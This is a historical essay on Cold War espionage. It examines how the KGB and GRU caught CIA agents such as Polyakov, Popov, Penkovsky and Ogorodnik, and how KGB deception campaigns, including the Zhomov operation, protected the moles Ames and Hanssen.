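Polyakov was born in Ukraine in 1921, won decorations as an artillery officer in the Second World War and then joined the GRU. On his first posting to New York he ran Soviet spies who had no diplomatic cover. He approached the FBI in November 1961, during his second posting there. One Russian account dates his spying from 1959, but the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper Pravda and the American accounts give 1961.

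His reasons are less certain. According to the Iofe Foundation's *Polyakov Dmitry Fyodorovich*, his youngest son fell ill in New York in 1961 and needed a $5,000 operation. The GRU refused to pay, and the child died. Sandy Grimes, a CIA officer who worked on the case from 1967, gave a political explanation in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Sandy Grimes* (1998). She believed that Polyakov loved Russia but distrusted its leaders, and that he thought the West was too weak to resist them without his help. Money was hardly a motive. According to Time, he accepted no more than $3,000 a year, mostly as power tools, fishing gear and shotguns.

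In return, Polyakov gave the Americans intelligence on almost every subject a Soviet officer had access to. He exposed Frank Bossard, a missile researcher in a British ministry, and Jack Dunlap, an American sergeant who carried documents for the National Security Agency. In Rangoon in the late 1960s, he passed on everything the Soviet listening post there had collected about the Chinese and Vietnamese armed forces. He then ran the GRU's China section in Moscow, where he photographed documents on the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union. A CIA analyst used this material in a paper that helped President Nixon and Henry Kissinger prepare their opening to China in 1972.

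His promotion to general in 1974 widened his access. He gave the CIA a list, several inches thick, of the Western military technologies that Soviet spies were seeking, and more than a hundred issues of the secret edition of *Military Thought*, the Soviet general staff's journal of strategy. The CIA filled 25 file drawers with his documents and the transcripts of his briefings.

Polyakov betrayed 19 illegals and more than 150 foreign agents, and identified 1,500 officers as members of the GRU, according to Espionage History Archive's *Washington's GRU General* (2016), translated from a 1999 Russian book. An illegal is an intelligence officer who lives abroad under a false identity and has no visible link to an embassy. John Mabey of the FBI recalled, in an interview published by the National Security Archive, that Polyakov had reported that the GRU changed its whole system for illegals because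 the other side was exposing too many of them. The GRU had therefore noticed its losses, but it did not trace them to Polyakov.

He gave the watchers little to find. He lived modestly, and the CIA let him choose the hiding places in Moscow because he understood conditions there better than it did. To send a message, he typed it into a hand-held device that encrypted it, then rode a tram past the American embassy, where the device transmitted the text in 2.6 seconds. The CIA also improved his standing with his superiors by supplying him with minor secrets and with two Americans who worked for the CIA but whom he could present as his own recruits.

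At the end of 1979, in his first months as a spy, Hanssen told the GRU that Polyakov was working for the Americans. Polyakov was then on a second tour in New Delhi, and in June 1980 the GRU suddenly ordered him home. His CIA case officer told him that he would always be welcome in the United States, and Polyakov replied that he was never going there. When he was asked what would happen if Moscow found him out, he answered with the Russian words for a common, unmarked grave.

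No arrest followed. Polyakov retired that year on health grounds. According to the Iofe Foundation, he then took a civilian job in the GRU's personnel department, where he could see the files of all its employees.

In June 1985 Ames gave Polyakov's name to the KGB. Grimes, who later helped to catch Ames, could not understand why Ames would condemn an old man who had left the service, and suspected that he had hardly thought about it. The KGB's Third Chief Directorate, its military branch, took up the case and arrested Polyakov in 1986. Polyakov made admissions under interrogation at Lefortovo. The Military Collegium sentenced him to death in 1988, and he was executed on 15 March that year.

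The outside world learned of the case from Pravda in January 1990. The newspaper reported that the KGB had caught Polyakov sending messages to the CIA, and it credited an investigator, Aleksandr Dukhanin. Wines reported in The New York Times that month that American experts doubted this account. Some believed that Polyakov had already stopped spying, and some also suspected that the article was meant to rescue Dukhanin's career after complaints about his handling of a corruption case. The Russian book of 1999 mentions Dukhanin only as one of the men who questioned Polyakov in prison.

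Many former CIA officials and the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright believed that Polyakov had been a Soviet plant all along. The CIA had reviewed the question more than once, and an inquiry in the early 1980s concluded that nobody could substantiate the charge. The theory is very hard to sustain because the Soviets executed him, and because both Hanssen and Ames found him in American files as a genuine source.

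When Ames's arrest in 1994 seemed to explain Polyakov's death, journalists and the CIA blamed Ames alone. Time did so that August, and again the following year in its extract from the book on Ames. They had no reason to look further, because Hanssen was still working undetected at the FBI. Even after his arrest in February 2001, investigators thought he had begun spying in 1985. His guilty plea that July revealed that he had begun in 1979, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hanssen Pleads Guilty to Spying*. Lawyers familiar with the case told reporters he had admitted naming Polyakov that year, which meant that the first lead had come from him.

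### The years between the tip and the arrest

More than six years passed between Hanssen's tip and the arrest. No GRU document explains the delay, and the evidence for the possible explanations varies widely in quality.

The simplest explanation for why the GRU did not act against Polyakov is that it had too little evidence. Hanssen told the GRU that he worked for the FBI but did not give his name, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The accusation against the general therefore came from an anonymous employee of a hostile service, which might have been trying to destroy a successful officer. Polyakov also had a good record, which the CIA had helped to build. Gordievsky's case indirectly supports this explanation, since the KGB left him free even when it told him that he was a traitor.

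There is direct testimony that senior officials did not want to believe Polyakov was a traitor. According to the Russian account that Espionage History Archive translated, military counterintelligence officers asked for permission to investigate him long before his exposure. A deputy chairman of the KGB refused, saying "An intelligence general cannot be a traitor." The story appeared more than a decade after the arrest, in a book that flatters the investigators, and it doesn't say when the officers made their request. If they made it after Hanssen's tip, the KGB wasted a lead. If it came earlier, the KGB's own officers had suspected Polyakov before any known mole named him, and his case would be a partial exception to the usual order of events.

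The GRU may have retired Polyakov quietly to avoid embarrassment. A trial would have revealed that one of its generals had worked for the Americans for most of his career, while retirement would have removed him from foreign posts without a scandal. His sudden recall in June 1980, about half a year after the tip, fits this explanation. But he was almost 59, and his age or health could also explain his retirement. If the Iofe Foundation is right that he was given a job in the personnel department, that is strong evidence against the embarrassment explanation, because the GRU would hardly have given its staff files to someone it believed was a spy.

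The same job makes it less likely that the GRU was using Polyakov to pass false information to the Americans. The Southeast Missourian, reporting the lawyers' disclosure in 2001, carried the suggestion that the GRU had either protected him or used him in this way. Little beyond the dates supports this suggestion, and within months the GRU brought him home from India, where he had been able to meet his case officer.

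Rivalry between the KGB and the GRU could explain the delay, even if nobody decided to spare him. The KGB had the power to investigate a general, so the GRU would have had to hand one of its most senior officers to a competitor. If the GRU kept Hanssen's tip to itself, the KGB first received the name from Ames in June 1985 and arrested him the following year, after an interval similar to those in the other cases. Hanssen's account of his 1993 approach to the GRU suggests that the KGB did not always share information with it, but nobody has shown that the GRU withheld the 1979 tip from the KGB.

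The GRU might also have wanted to protect Hanssen, though no known evidence supports this. Few people in the FBI knew about Polyakov, so arresting him in 1980 could have started a search for the person who had betrayed him. This motive would have been much weaker after the spring of 1981, when Hanssen broke off contact. In 1985, the KGB made quick arrests even though they put Ames in similar danger.

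The best-supported explanation is that the evidence was thin and senior officials did not believe it. It fits the dates at least as well to suppose that nobody told the KGB, but that remains a guess. Whichever explanation is right, Hanssen's information was correct but had little visible effect, except perhaps Polyakov's early recall. Polyakov's superiors did not have to believe an anonymous American, and a prosecutor could not have used the information in court. Ames's list went to the KGB, which could open an investigation. Even then the KGB needed the man within reach, and a telephone call to Kiev was enough to keep Bokhan out of it.

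## How the KGB hid its sources

When Moscow recalled Sergei Bokhan from Athens in May 1985, the KGB lost the chance to arrest him and the CIA got an early warning. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, officials in the operations directorate began to sense a security problem that month, when Moscow suddenly called one of their agents home. Every later arrest added to the warning. When a service loses an agent, it looks into who knew about him, and each further loss shortens the list of people who could have betrayed all of the lost agents.

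Arrests can quickly shorten the list of people who might be the mole. Suppose that 200 employees know something about a service's agents, and that a quarter of them know about any particular agent. The first arrest leaves 50 suspects. If access to each case is independent, a second arrest leaves about 12 and a third leaves three. Real access lists overlap much more than this, because the same managers and branch chiefs see most of the files, so the number of suspects falls more slowly. A service with a good mole therefore has reason to leave some of the agents he names free, move them away from secrets, or space out their arrests and use different pretexts.

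### The danger of quick arrests

In 1985 and 1986 the KGB risked exposing its source by arresting CIA agents in quick succession. In September 1985 the CIA learned that the KGB had arrested one of its agents in Moscow. By January it had learned of two more arrests, both of agents who had been serving abroad. The three were among the CIA's most important human sources, and Edward Lee Howard had not known about any of them. "They were wrapping up our cases with reckless abandon," one CIA officer said. The agency's spy catchers had assumed that if the KGB ever recruited a CIA officer, it would certainly not draw attention to him by arresting everyone he knew about.

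Ames said his handlers admitted that they had put him in danger. They told him they regretted it, but believed the political leadership felt it had little choice. This may not be the whole truth, since the handlers had an interest in keeping Ames calm and blaming the politicians was a convenient way to do it. But their account is plausible, because each month the men on Ames's list stayed free gave them more time to pass secrets to the Americans or to learn about him.

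Once the arrests had begun, the KGB could protect him only by giving the CIA another explanation for them.

### The CIA's first explanations

The CIA looked in the wrong place without much help from the KGB. Late in 1985 it suspected that the KGB was reading its messages to and from the field, so it ran tests. In such a test, a service typically sends false information that its opponent would want to act on over the suspect channel, then watches for a reaction. The CIA saw no reaction, which was reassuring, though a patient opponent might have read the message and done nothing.

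CIA director William Casey had a senior official review the lost cases. In a memorandum of nine or ten pages, the official concluded that each loss could be explained by problems in that particular case. CIA officers never entirely gave up the idea that every case had carried "the seeds of its own destruction". But almost any agent's file will contain a missed signal or a careless meeting if someone reads it after his arrest. To show that such mistakes had caused the losses, the CIA would have had to find fewer of them in the files of agents who survived. Its four-person task force, set up in October 1986, never fully studied those surviving cases.

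By November 1986 there had been far too many losses for them to be separate accidents. That month the head of Soviet counterintelligence in the SE Division listed 45 Soviet and East European cases and two technical operations that the other side had exposed or that showed signs of trouble. Two months later he wrote that he knew of no remaining Soviet case "that is producing anything worthwhile". Yet newer agents seemed to be surviving, and some officers later took this to mean that whatever had caused the losses had stopped.

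The KGB's deception campaign encouraged both of the CIA's explanations that did not involve a mole. In the first story Orleans identifies, the KGB had technical access to the secrets of the CIA's Moscow station, its office in the American embassy. In the second, surveillance had exposed the agents because the Second Chief Directorate's watchers were so good and the CIA's methods so poor. Ames could have told Moscow which theories his colleagues favoured, but no public source shows that he did so before the KGB chose its stories.

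Between March and October 1986, a CIA officer in Bonn received six anonymous letters from someone claiming to be a KGB officer. The writer, whom the CIA called Mister X, said that a technical penetration of the CIA's Moscow station had exposed an agent the CIA had recently lost. The CIA later concluded that Mister X did not exist and that the letters were disinformation.

CIA officials described several other methods to the Senate committee, which dates the start of the campaign to October 1985. The KGB gave false explanations of earlier arrests to agents whom Ames had betrayed but who were still free. These agents passed the explanations to the CIA in good faith, and the KGB later arrested them too. The KGB also had one prisoner contact a person in the United States so that the FBI would think the prisoner was safe. Soviet officials who met CIA officers let slip that some agents had been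 lost through carelessness or personal failings on the American side.

The CIA and FBI recognised some of these tricks, and by late 1986 they had begun to suspect a pattern. According to the committee, however, recognising a trick brought investigators no closer to concluding that the KGB was protecting a human source. That conclusion was harder to reach than it looks now, because a false story showed only that the KGB wanted to hide how it had found the agents, and it would have wanted to hide a bug or a broken cipher as much as a mole. But the KGB would hardly have written letters advertising a real bug in the Moscow station, so once the CIA had decided that Mister X was a fraud, his letters were evidence against such a bug.

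### Howard and Lonetree

Two real cases misled the investigators at least as much as these inventions. Howard's flight in September 1985 gave the CIA a culprit just as the bad news was arriving. The KGB encouraged the CIA to suspect him by spreading a rumour among its own staff that he was mainly to blame. Anything the CIA could check about Howard's access or his meetings in Vienna would have supported the rumour.

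The SE Division understood by the end of 1985 that Howard's betrayal could not explain all its losses, but it took much longer to work out how many it did explain. In mid-1988 the CIA counted 16 recruited agents whom the KGB had exposed in 1985 and 1986. Howard had certainly known about three of them and might have known details of seven more. He could have known nothing about the other six, so somebody or something else had exposed them.

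The other real case began at the Marine Corps Ball in Moscow in November 1985. According to Kennedy's *How a Sex-and-Spy Scandal Rattled the U.S. Embassy in Moscow* (2026), Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the embassy, met Violetta Seina at the ball. She was a Soviet translator at the embassy and worked for the KGB, which used her to draw him into passing information. After a transfer to Vienna, he confessed to a CIA officer in December 1986. Two months later another Marine, Corporal Arnold Bracey, told naval investigators that Lonetree had admitted letting KGB men into the Moscow embassy.

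If that was true, the KGB might have read the CIA station's files, which would have explained the losses without a traitor in the CIA. The task force and much of the rest of the government spent months trying to find out. Bracey took back his statement. Lonetree, whom a court-martial sentenced to 30 years, denied letting anyone in, and polygraph tests supported him. By the end of August 1987, most of the task force considered the affair a "dry hole". Even so, when the CIA and FBI teams met in February 1988, they were still concentrating on the possibility that a technical penetration of the embassy explained most of the losses.

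Nothing suggests that the KGB recruited Lonetree to protect Ames, or that it wanted him to confess. But in September 1987 Ames wrote to the KGB from Rome that the case would divert attention from him.

### The Zhomov operation

The KGB's most ambitious deception used one of its own officers, Aleksandr Zhomov. He was 32, had served in the KGB for ten years and spoke near-native English. He worked in the Second Chief Directorate department that dealt with Americans in Moscow, where he supervised the teams that followed CIA officers every day. In late December 1986 Valentin Klimenko, a senior officer in the same department, is said to have met him privately, away from KGB property, and given him a month to plan something special for the Americans.

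The KGB broke two of its habits by using Zhomov. It seldom gave a dangle valuable true information, because the officers who approved the release feared that a superior might later call it treason. It also avoided sending its own staff officers, who knew a great deal and might really defect. In 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA case officer, reviewed Soviet volunteers whom the agency had dismissed as false and found that most had probably been genuine. None of the cases he studied involved a KGB staff officer sent as a dangle. By the 1980s many people in the SE Division had turned this observation into a rule that the KGB did not dangle staff officers, though Gerber does not seem to have claimed that it never would. Ames advised the KGB on improving its false volunteers, and Orleans thinks Ames probably told it about the rule.

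In May 1987, Zhomov passed a package to Jack Downing, the CIA's chief in Moscow, in the last car of the Red Arrow, the overnight train from Moscow to Leningrad. It contained a long letter and recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. Zhomov described his job accurately but did not give his name. He wrote that the Soviet system frustrated him, that his marriage was failing, and that he would spy for the CIA because he wanted to live in America. The CIA gave him the code name GTPROLOGUE.

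The letter also set out how they would communicate. On Friday nights Downing was to park outside one of several restaurants or cinemas, leave his car unlocked with his briefcase inside, and go in for a meal or a film. Zhomov would get into the car on the pretext of searching the briefcase for the KGB, and leave documents in it. If Downing wanted to send a message, he would leave it in a specially marked envelope for Zhomov to take. The train was a backup channel. Zhomov decided when they made contact, which was about once a month, on a Friday Downing could not predict. No CIA officer ever got to question him at length. If the CIA asked for a proper meeting, he could reply that his own surveillance teams would notice his absence.

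Zhomov's second delivery, in June, warned that the KGB was about to send the Moscow station a series of attractive false volunteers to keep it too busy to deal with real ones. Volunteers who matched his descriptions began to appear in July and kept coming for about five months. The CIA knew they were false but accepted them anyway, because turning them all away might have led the KGB to suspect Zhomov. They soon took up most of the station's time, so the CIA's effort to protect its informant helped the KGB achieve the purpose he had described.

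Zhomov also gave the CIA a complete and accurate list of its agents whom the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986, with what had happened to each. He falsely attributed every loss to skilled Soviet surveillance and to mistakes by the agents or their American case officers. The CIA could confirm much of the list from what it already knew, but it had no independent way to check the causes. Because Zhomov ran surveillance teams, he could plausibly have known how the agents were caught.

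The sources disagree about the dates. Orleans places the first approach in May 1987, the date he thinks most of the published evidence supports. A memoir by two CIA officers who investigated the losses dates the case from June 1988. The Senate committee gives the same month for the KGB's "most elaborate" ploy, in which an officer blamed the loss of five agents on poor methods. That ploy was almost certainly the Zhomov operation. Both dates might be right if Zhomov delivered the list a year after the meeting on the train.

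### The CIA's doubts and the failed escape

The CIA was suspicious of Zhomov from the start. Gerber, who now headed the SE Division, and his deputy Paul Redmond thought he had appeared at a remarkably convenient moment. They decided to run him anyway, because he would be a valuable source if he was genuine, and if he was not, his reports would show what the KGB wanted the CIA to believe.

This reasoning was sound, but it only worked if the CIA eventually decided which he was. Counterintelligence officers wanted to ask him hard questions, but some of the division's leaders resisted because pressing him might "make him mad". He gave vague or improbable answers to the questions that did reach him. He said he was saving his best information until he was safely out of the Soviet Union, yet he never asked when that would be. After the first deliveries, he gave the CIA nothing that would hurt the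 KGB. The CIA paid him a good deal of money, though claims that he received $1 million are unproven.

Another clue was that the KGB handled two of the false volunteers so clumsily that it gave them away. The CIA attributed this to the Second Chief Directorate's generally poor methods, even though Zhomov was telling the CIA that the same directorate had caught the agency's spies through sheer skill.

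In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former officer of the directorate, defected in New Jersey and recognised GTPROLOGUE in a photograph as his old colleague Zhomov. He knew nothing of the deception, but he said Zhomov was happily married and adored his daughter, which contradicted the story in the first letter. By April 1990 the five people at headquarters who knew about the case were voting informally after each exchange of messages. A majority judged Zhomov genuine in only about half of these votes.

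The CIA settled the matter by offering Zhomov the escape he had said he wanted. It sent him an altered American passport so that he could travel to Estonia and take the ferry to Helsinki. He was due to leave on 10 July 1990 but had not arrived by 14 July, so Mike Cline, Downing's successor in Moscow, took the Red Arrow train to Leningrad with his wife in case Zhomov tried to make contact. During the night a man slipped her a furious note, in which the writer complained that the passport was too dangerous to use and said he would have to lie low. In Leningrad the Clines were under heavy surveillance, and Zhomov was openly part of the surveillance team. The CIA concluded that the KGB had controlled him throughout. The KGB had learned an escape route and how the CIA prepared a passport for it.

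Ames unknowingly played a small part in the operation. In 1990 he warned his handlers that the CIA had a source called GTPROLOGUE, and they assured him that this man would not expose him. Since the KGB already knew every detail of the case, it could use Ames's reports to test how much he could see and whether he was still being honest. In 1989 Zhomov's information also helped persuade the CIA to disregard a genuine volunteer, the Soviet academic Sergey Fedorenko, because he might be under KGB control. Ames was one of the few people who disagreed.

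It is hard to judge how much the operation delayed Ames's capture. Orleans finds that nobody in the SE Division accepted Zhomov's explanation as fact, and sees no evidence that the CIA ever thought it more likely than a mole. The Senate committee says that analyzing Zhomov's information took two years. The CIA had so few people investigating the losses that even a story they only half believed could slow them down. But small staffs, false leads and the CIA's reluctance to suspect a colleague would have delayed the search even without Zhomov, and the investigation that finally caught Ames began with his spending.

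### Reports from controlled agents

The KGB could also hide an arrest by making it look as though the agent was still working. It could send the CIA material in his name or force him to cooperate, and it could offer new volunteers to replace the agents it had caught. Ames had told the KGB how the CIA tested whether an agent was genuine, so it knew what such material had to look like. Many of these reports mixed true and false information, and some reached the highest levels of the American government.

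After Ames's arrest, a team of intelligence officers and analysts spent a year and a half assessing the damage. According to a declassified CIA memo from January 1995, part of their method was to compare the case files of betrayed agents with the intelligence those agents supplied after the betrayal, looking for signs that someone had tampered with the intelligence. They then planned to ask people who had read the reports what effect the reports had.

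John Deutch, who became the CIA's director in 1995, was most disturbed by his own agency's conduct. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, Deutch (1995) said the CIA had passed on reports from agents it knew or suspected were under KGB control without telling readers, although its rules required a clear warning. In *Spy’s Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, Risen reports that the CIA found 35 reports from known double agents that lacked a proper warning, and 60 more from agents it had some suspicions about. Three of these 95 reports went to the president.

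The officers who prepared the reports apparently thought that much of the material was true and that a warning would distract readers from it. They may also have feared that warnings on so many reports would lead readers to ask how the KGB had gained control of the CIA's Soviet sources.

Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate committee, said that the false information had exaggerated Soviet military strength and might have led the Pentagon to waste billions of dollars on weapons. Intelligence officials replied that nobody buys a weapons system because of one spy's report. The damage assessment supported a weaker version of Specter's charge. According to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996), it confirmed that disinformation between 1985 and 1994 had led the CIA and the Pentagon to overestimate Russian military capability. Deutch told Congress that the disinformation "had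 a substantial role in shaping the debate", but he described its effect on particular weapons programmes as negligible in some cases and "measurable, but only on the margin" in others. The assessment team found no major case in which American or NATO negotiators had lost a concession on arms control because of the deception.

The effect of these reports is hard to separate from that of the arrests. Deutch also said that losing genuine agents had made it harder to see how far Soviet military technology was declining. An analyst who no longer heard from a source inside a weapons institute might have overestimated Soviet strength even if the KGB had sent nothing false.

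The CIA's Inspector General recommended holding 12 officers responsible, only one of whom still worked there. Deutch reprimanded that officer and reprimanded or warned four others. He said he would have dismissed two more if they had still been employed, and took no action against the other five. The Inspector General also blamed three former directors, William Webster, Robert Gates and James Woolsey. They protested that they could not have known the KGB was running the agents until they understood what had gone wrong in 1985 and 1986, according to Los Angeles Times' *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*. This is a weak defence for the agency, since some of its officers did know or suspect, but a better one for the directors if, as Gates argued in Los Angeles Times' *Gates Says Aides Failed to Tell Him About Ames*, managers in the operations directorate had deliberately withheld information from him.

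### Why the KGB's own accounts are unreliable

The deception still makes it harder to find out how the KGB caught spies. KGB leaders privately ranked penetration first, as in the January 1984 report quoted in The Moscow Times, but from 1986 at the latest the KGB was telling the CIA that surveillance had exposed the agents. A Soviet claim that surveillance caught a particular agent may therefore come from an old cover story. For example, Pravda published its account of Polyakov's capture while Ames and Hanssen were still undetected, and whatever the newspaper's motive, the account protected them.

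The KGB spread the story about Howard among its own staff, so a retired officer who sincerely blames him for an arrest may be repeating something his service wanted him to believe. Other witnesses have reputations to protect. Klimenko, who rose to general in the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, published a memoir in 2018 that describes the Zhomov case in some detail. Orleans declined to rely on it because it contradicts the other published accounts on important points and nothing else supports its version.

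Surveillance may still have caught some spies. It was a believable cover story partly because CIA officers in Moscow already feared that the KGB had found a way to follow them undetected. But a Soviet account that credits surveillance with catching an agent needs support from evidence the KGB did not control, such as an American record showing that the agent was in trouble before any mole could have named him.

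## What surveillance inside the Soviet Union could find

For several Cold War cases, records that the KGB never held make it possible to check how much its surveillance officers in Moscow found on their own. The CIA has released parts of its files on the GRU officer Pyotr Popov and published accounts of Oleg Penkovsky and Adolf Tolkachev. The Czechoslovak secret police kept the reports of an agent who worked inside the CIA.

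### How the KGB watched foreigners

The Second Chief Directorate could not follow every Soviet official who knew secrets, so it concentrated on the foreigners those officials might meet. One section of its First Department worked only against spying from the American embassy, according to Orleans. In the early 1960s, Moscow had tens of thousands of KGB officers, many of them working under cover to watch a small pool of diplomats, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow's 1960s British Community*.

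Even a force of this size could not follow every foreigner all the time. Royden's *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* describes how CIA officers took advantage of that. An officer would go shopping, walk the dog and take his children out in different parts of the city, week after week, until the watchers grew bored and moved on to someone else. Before a meeting, he travelled around Moscow to check whether anyone was following him. If someone was, he did not go to the meeting, and the agent waited in vain.

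When a dull routine was not enough, officers used disguise. One evening in June 1980 John Guilsher, Tolkachev's first case officer, drove to the embassy as if he were going to dinner there. He left in another vehicle, disguised, then put on a Russian workman's clothes, ate a good deal of garlic and splashed himself with vodka. Late in 1982, after heavy surveillance had stopped several meetings, the CIA tried a new method. A case officer jumped from a slowly moving car just after it had turned out of the watchers' sight, and the driver raised a dummy of a man's head and shoulders to take his place. The CIA used the dummy sparingly because the KGB, once it realised it had lost someone, might let the air out of officers' tyres and follow everyone more closely for a while.

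Because of KGB surveillance, Western services had much less time with their agents inside the Soviet Union than abroad. When Penkovsky visited London in the spring of 1961, CIA and MI6 officers talked to him for 52 hours in 17 meetings, according to *Review Essay The Courier* (Burkett, 2022). They had another 47 hours with him that summer. In Moscow, he met his contact, Janet Chisholm, the wife of MI6's chief there, briefly in the entrance halls of apartment buildings. Popov had been able to sit down with his case officer in Vienna and Berlin, but back in Moscow he passed a notebook in the men's room of a restaurant.

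Agents who could not travel depended on dead drops, coded telephone calls and radio. The CIA left Tolkachev's first instructions in a dirty mitten beside a phone booth. He disliked dead drops and argued that they were no safer than meetings, since a case officer had to escape surveillance for either. The CIA came to agree and met him more than 20 times.

Fear of the KGB also made the CIA reluctant to accept volunteers. Tolkachev approached Americans seven times between January 1977 and March 1978 before anyone from the CIA spoke to him. Headquarters feared that the KGB had sent him as bait. It refused him again in January 1978, partly because it had had to send two case officers home from Moscow the previous year after the KGB broke up their cases. In the note he handed over on his seventh approach, Tolkachev wrote that he would give up if nobody answered. Other would-be agents may have given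 up sooner or never tried, and they would not appear on any list of captured spies.

### Popov: a posted letter or George Blake

Popov volunteered to the Americans in Vienna at the beginning of 1953 and spied for them for nearly six years before the GRU sent him back to Moscow late in 1958. The KGB arrested him in February 1959.

In the Russian account, surveillance exposed Popov. According to Gateway to Russia's *How a Soviet military intelligence officer became the first CIA double agent*, an American embassy employee gave him away by accidentally sending a letter to his home with a return address on the envelope. A summary of the case declassified by the CIA (2022) confirms that there was such a letter. On 21 January 1959 a CIA officer was supposed to post it only if Popov missed a meeting that evening. Popov came, but someone misunderstood a signal and the officer posted the letter anyway.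 Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who later defected, said that KGB watchers saw the officer post the letter and recovered it from the mailbox.

Popov was in trouble by then. In October 1958 a drunken GRU officer in Vienna had tried to get into the apartment of a woman named Mili, and the Austrian police had arrested him. The GRU checked its files, found that Mili had once worked for Popov and questioned him about his letters to her, according to the CIA's *Popov The Conformist Who Failed* (2022). The GRU had good reason to worry, because evidence suggests that she had become an informant for the Austrian police. Popov also believed that his superiors distrusted his best recruit, an American student whom the CIA had secretly supplied to help Popov's career. The GRU dismissed Popov for misconduct before the CIA posted its letter.

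The alternative explanation is that information from George Blake, an MI6 officer who spied for the KGB, led to Popov's arrest. After arresting Popov, the KGB made him keep meeting the CIA, now with a microphone under his clothes. In September 1959 he secretly passed the CIA a message on eight scraps of paper rolled to the size of a cigarette. He wrote that the KGB was controlling him, and that his interrogators had been very interested in something to do with Marshal Zhukov, the former defence minister. Popov had given the CIA a report on a speech by Zhukov, and Blake had passed that report back to Moscow.

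The CIA at first thought the message was a hoax, since a prisoner could hardly have smuggled it out of a KGB jail. It later decided the message was genuine, because so much of it harmed the KGB. The CIA believed the interrogators asked about Zhukov to confirm they had caught the man who leaked the speech.

If so, Blake had told the KGB that there was a leak. Popov's message does not show that this information led the KGB to him. The interrogators would have asked the same question if they had caught him through the posted letter and had not yet solved the leak of the speech. The GRU's inquiry put Popov under suspicion of indiscretion, and the letter is the earliest known evidence that connected him with the CIA. There is therefore a strong case that surveillance exposed Popov, although Blake's information may have made the KGB more alert.

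### Penkovsky: the watch on Janet Chisholm or an earlier tip

Viktor Cherkashin, a retired KGB colonel, regarded Penkovsky as the only spy Soviet counterintelligence had found through his own mistakes. Duns writes in *The Slow Drip Of History* that the Russians have always said routine surveillance first detected Penkovsky, and that most Western writers now accept this.

Even on the Russian account, the surveillance relied on information from a mole. Blake had known Janet Chisholm in Berlin and had identified her husband, Roderick, to the KGB years earlier, so the watchers knew which family to follow.

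KGB surveillance teams missed Janet Chisholm's first meeting with Penkovsky, in July 1961, when he gave her seven rolls of film at a playground. They did photograph Greville Wynne, the British businessman who carried material for Penkovsky, as he entered the Chisholms' apartment. But the GRU believed that Penkovsky had recruited Wynne to collect industrial secrets, which gave it an innocent explanation for him. Penkovsky was able to travel to Paris that September. In July 1962, KGB officers were listening when he broke down in Wynne's hotel room, and they searched the room the same night. That September they poisoned him to get him into hospital, and found his spy camera in his desk while he was away.

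Several CIA officers doubted that surveillance had come first. Leonard McCoy, who worked on the case, thought Moscow had most likely learned of Penkovsky's betrayal from William Whalen and Jack Dunlap, two Americans who were selling it secrets. Dunlap, the National Security Agency sergeant whom Polyakov exposed, saw some of Penkovsky's material. Rodney Carlson, who met Penkovsky in Moscow for the CIA, cited a KGB officer's remark in 1990 that he still could not reveal how the KGB had caught Penkovsky. Such secrecy would be odd if the KGB had spotted him by chance in the street. The remark is weak evidence, though, because intelligence officers are often secretive about ordinary methods too.

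Tennent Bagley, another CIA officer, argued that the KGB had detected Penkovsky within two weeks of his recruitment in April 1961. This is hard to believe, because the KGB would have had to let him return to London and then go to Paris, knowing that he would spend days telling the CIA and MI6 about Soviet missiles. The KGB sometimes accepted serious losses to protect a mole, but a loss like this would have been extraordinary.

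A later and vaguer tip is more plausible. Dunlap could have told Moscow which Soviet documents were reaching Washington without knowing who had supplied them. Penkovsky had to sign for the secret papers he photographed in the GRU's library, so investigators could have listed the readers and looked for one who also met foreigners. No public evidence shows that they did. Apart from Blake's help in choosing whom to watch, surveillance alone may have caught Penkovsky, or a second source may have guided it.

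### Ogorodnik: Karel Koecher's partial tip

Aleksandr Ogorodnik was a Soviet diplomat in Bogotá, Colombia. The CIA recruited him there in 1973, according to its *TRIGON Spies Passing in the Night*, or in January 1974, according to its *Fountain Pen Concealment*. In October 1974 he went home to a job in the Foreign Ministry with a cyanide capsule hidden in a pen. When the KGB arrested him in 1977, he swallowed the poison and died.

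Soviet accounts attribute Ogorodnik's capture to painstaking counterintelligence work. Martha Peterson, his CIA case officer in Moscow, rejects this in her memoir, according to *Ex-CIA officer sheds light* (Fitsanakis, 2020). According to the memoir's website (Widow Spy, 2020), the KGB routinely followed American men it took for CIA officers, but Peterson found soon after she arrived that nobody was following her. If she was right, the KGB could not have discovered Ogorodnik by watching her.

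The usual explanation is that Karel Koecher exposed Ogorodnik. The Czechoslovak secret police had sent Koecher and his wife Hana to the West in 1965 to infiltrate American intelligence, and by 1974 he was working for the CIA as a translator. According to *Widow Spy*, he transcribed conversations between Ogorodnik and the CIA, then reported that the agency had recruited a Soviet Foreign Ministry official.

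Koecher's own reports were much less definite, at least until the summer of 1975. Žáček found them in the Czechoslovak files and describes them in *The “Rino” Case* (2022). Koecher's unit transcribed recordings from tapped telephones and bugged rooms at communist embassies, including calls on four Soviet telephone lines in Bogotá. In August 1974 he told his Czechoslovak handler that the CIA was preparing to recruit someone on the Soviet staff there, but he did not know whom. A few months later he reported that the attempt had taken place that summer. He added that if no Soviet official had told the KGB about an approach, it must have succeeded.

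In March 1975 Koecher named three Soviet officials who interested the CIA. One was Ogorodnik, who belonged to a local club, owned a car and clearly had money. Koecher did not expect him to cooperate. He thought another man, Viktor Fedyanin, would be the easiest to persuade, and in May he recommended that the KGB watch Fedyanin more closely. He stressed that he had no specific evidence and did not want to cast suspicion on an innocent man.

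The Czechoslovak service passed Koecher's information to the KGB, whose chairman, Yuri Andropov, valued it at $20,000. The information narrowed the search from the whole Foreign Ministry to the small staff of one embassy, but if the KGB had followed Koecher's advice, it would have concentrated on the wrong man. The KGB may have had another source. Otherwise someone in Moscow had to work out that Ogorodnik was the spy, probably by watching him and searching his home. Peterson is probably right that the first lead came from Koecher, and the Soviet accounts may be right that a good deal of work followed.

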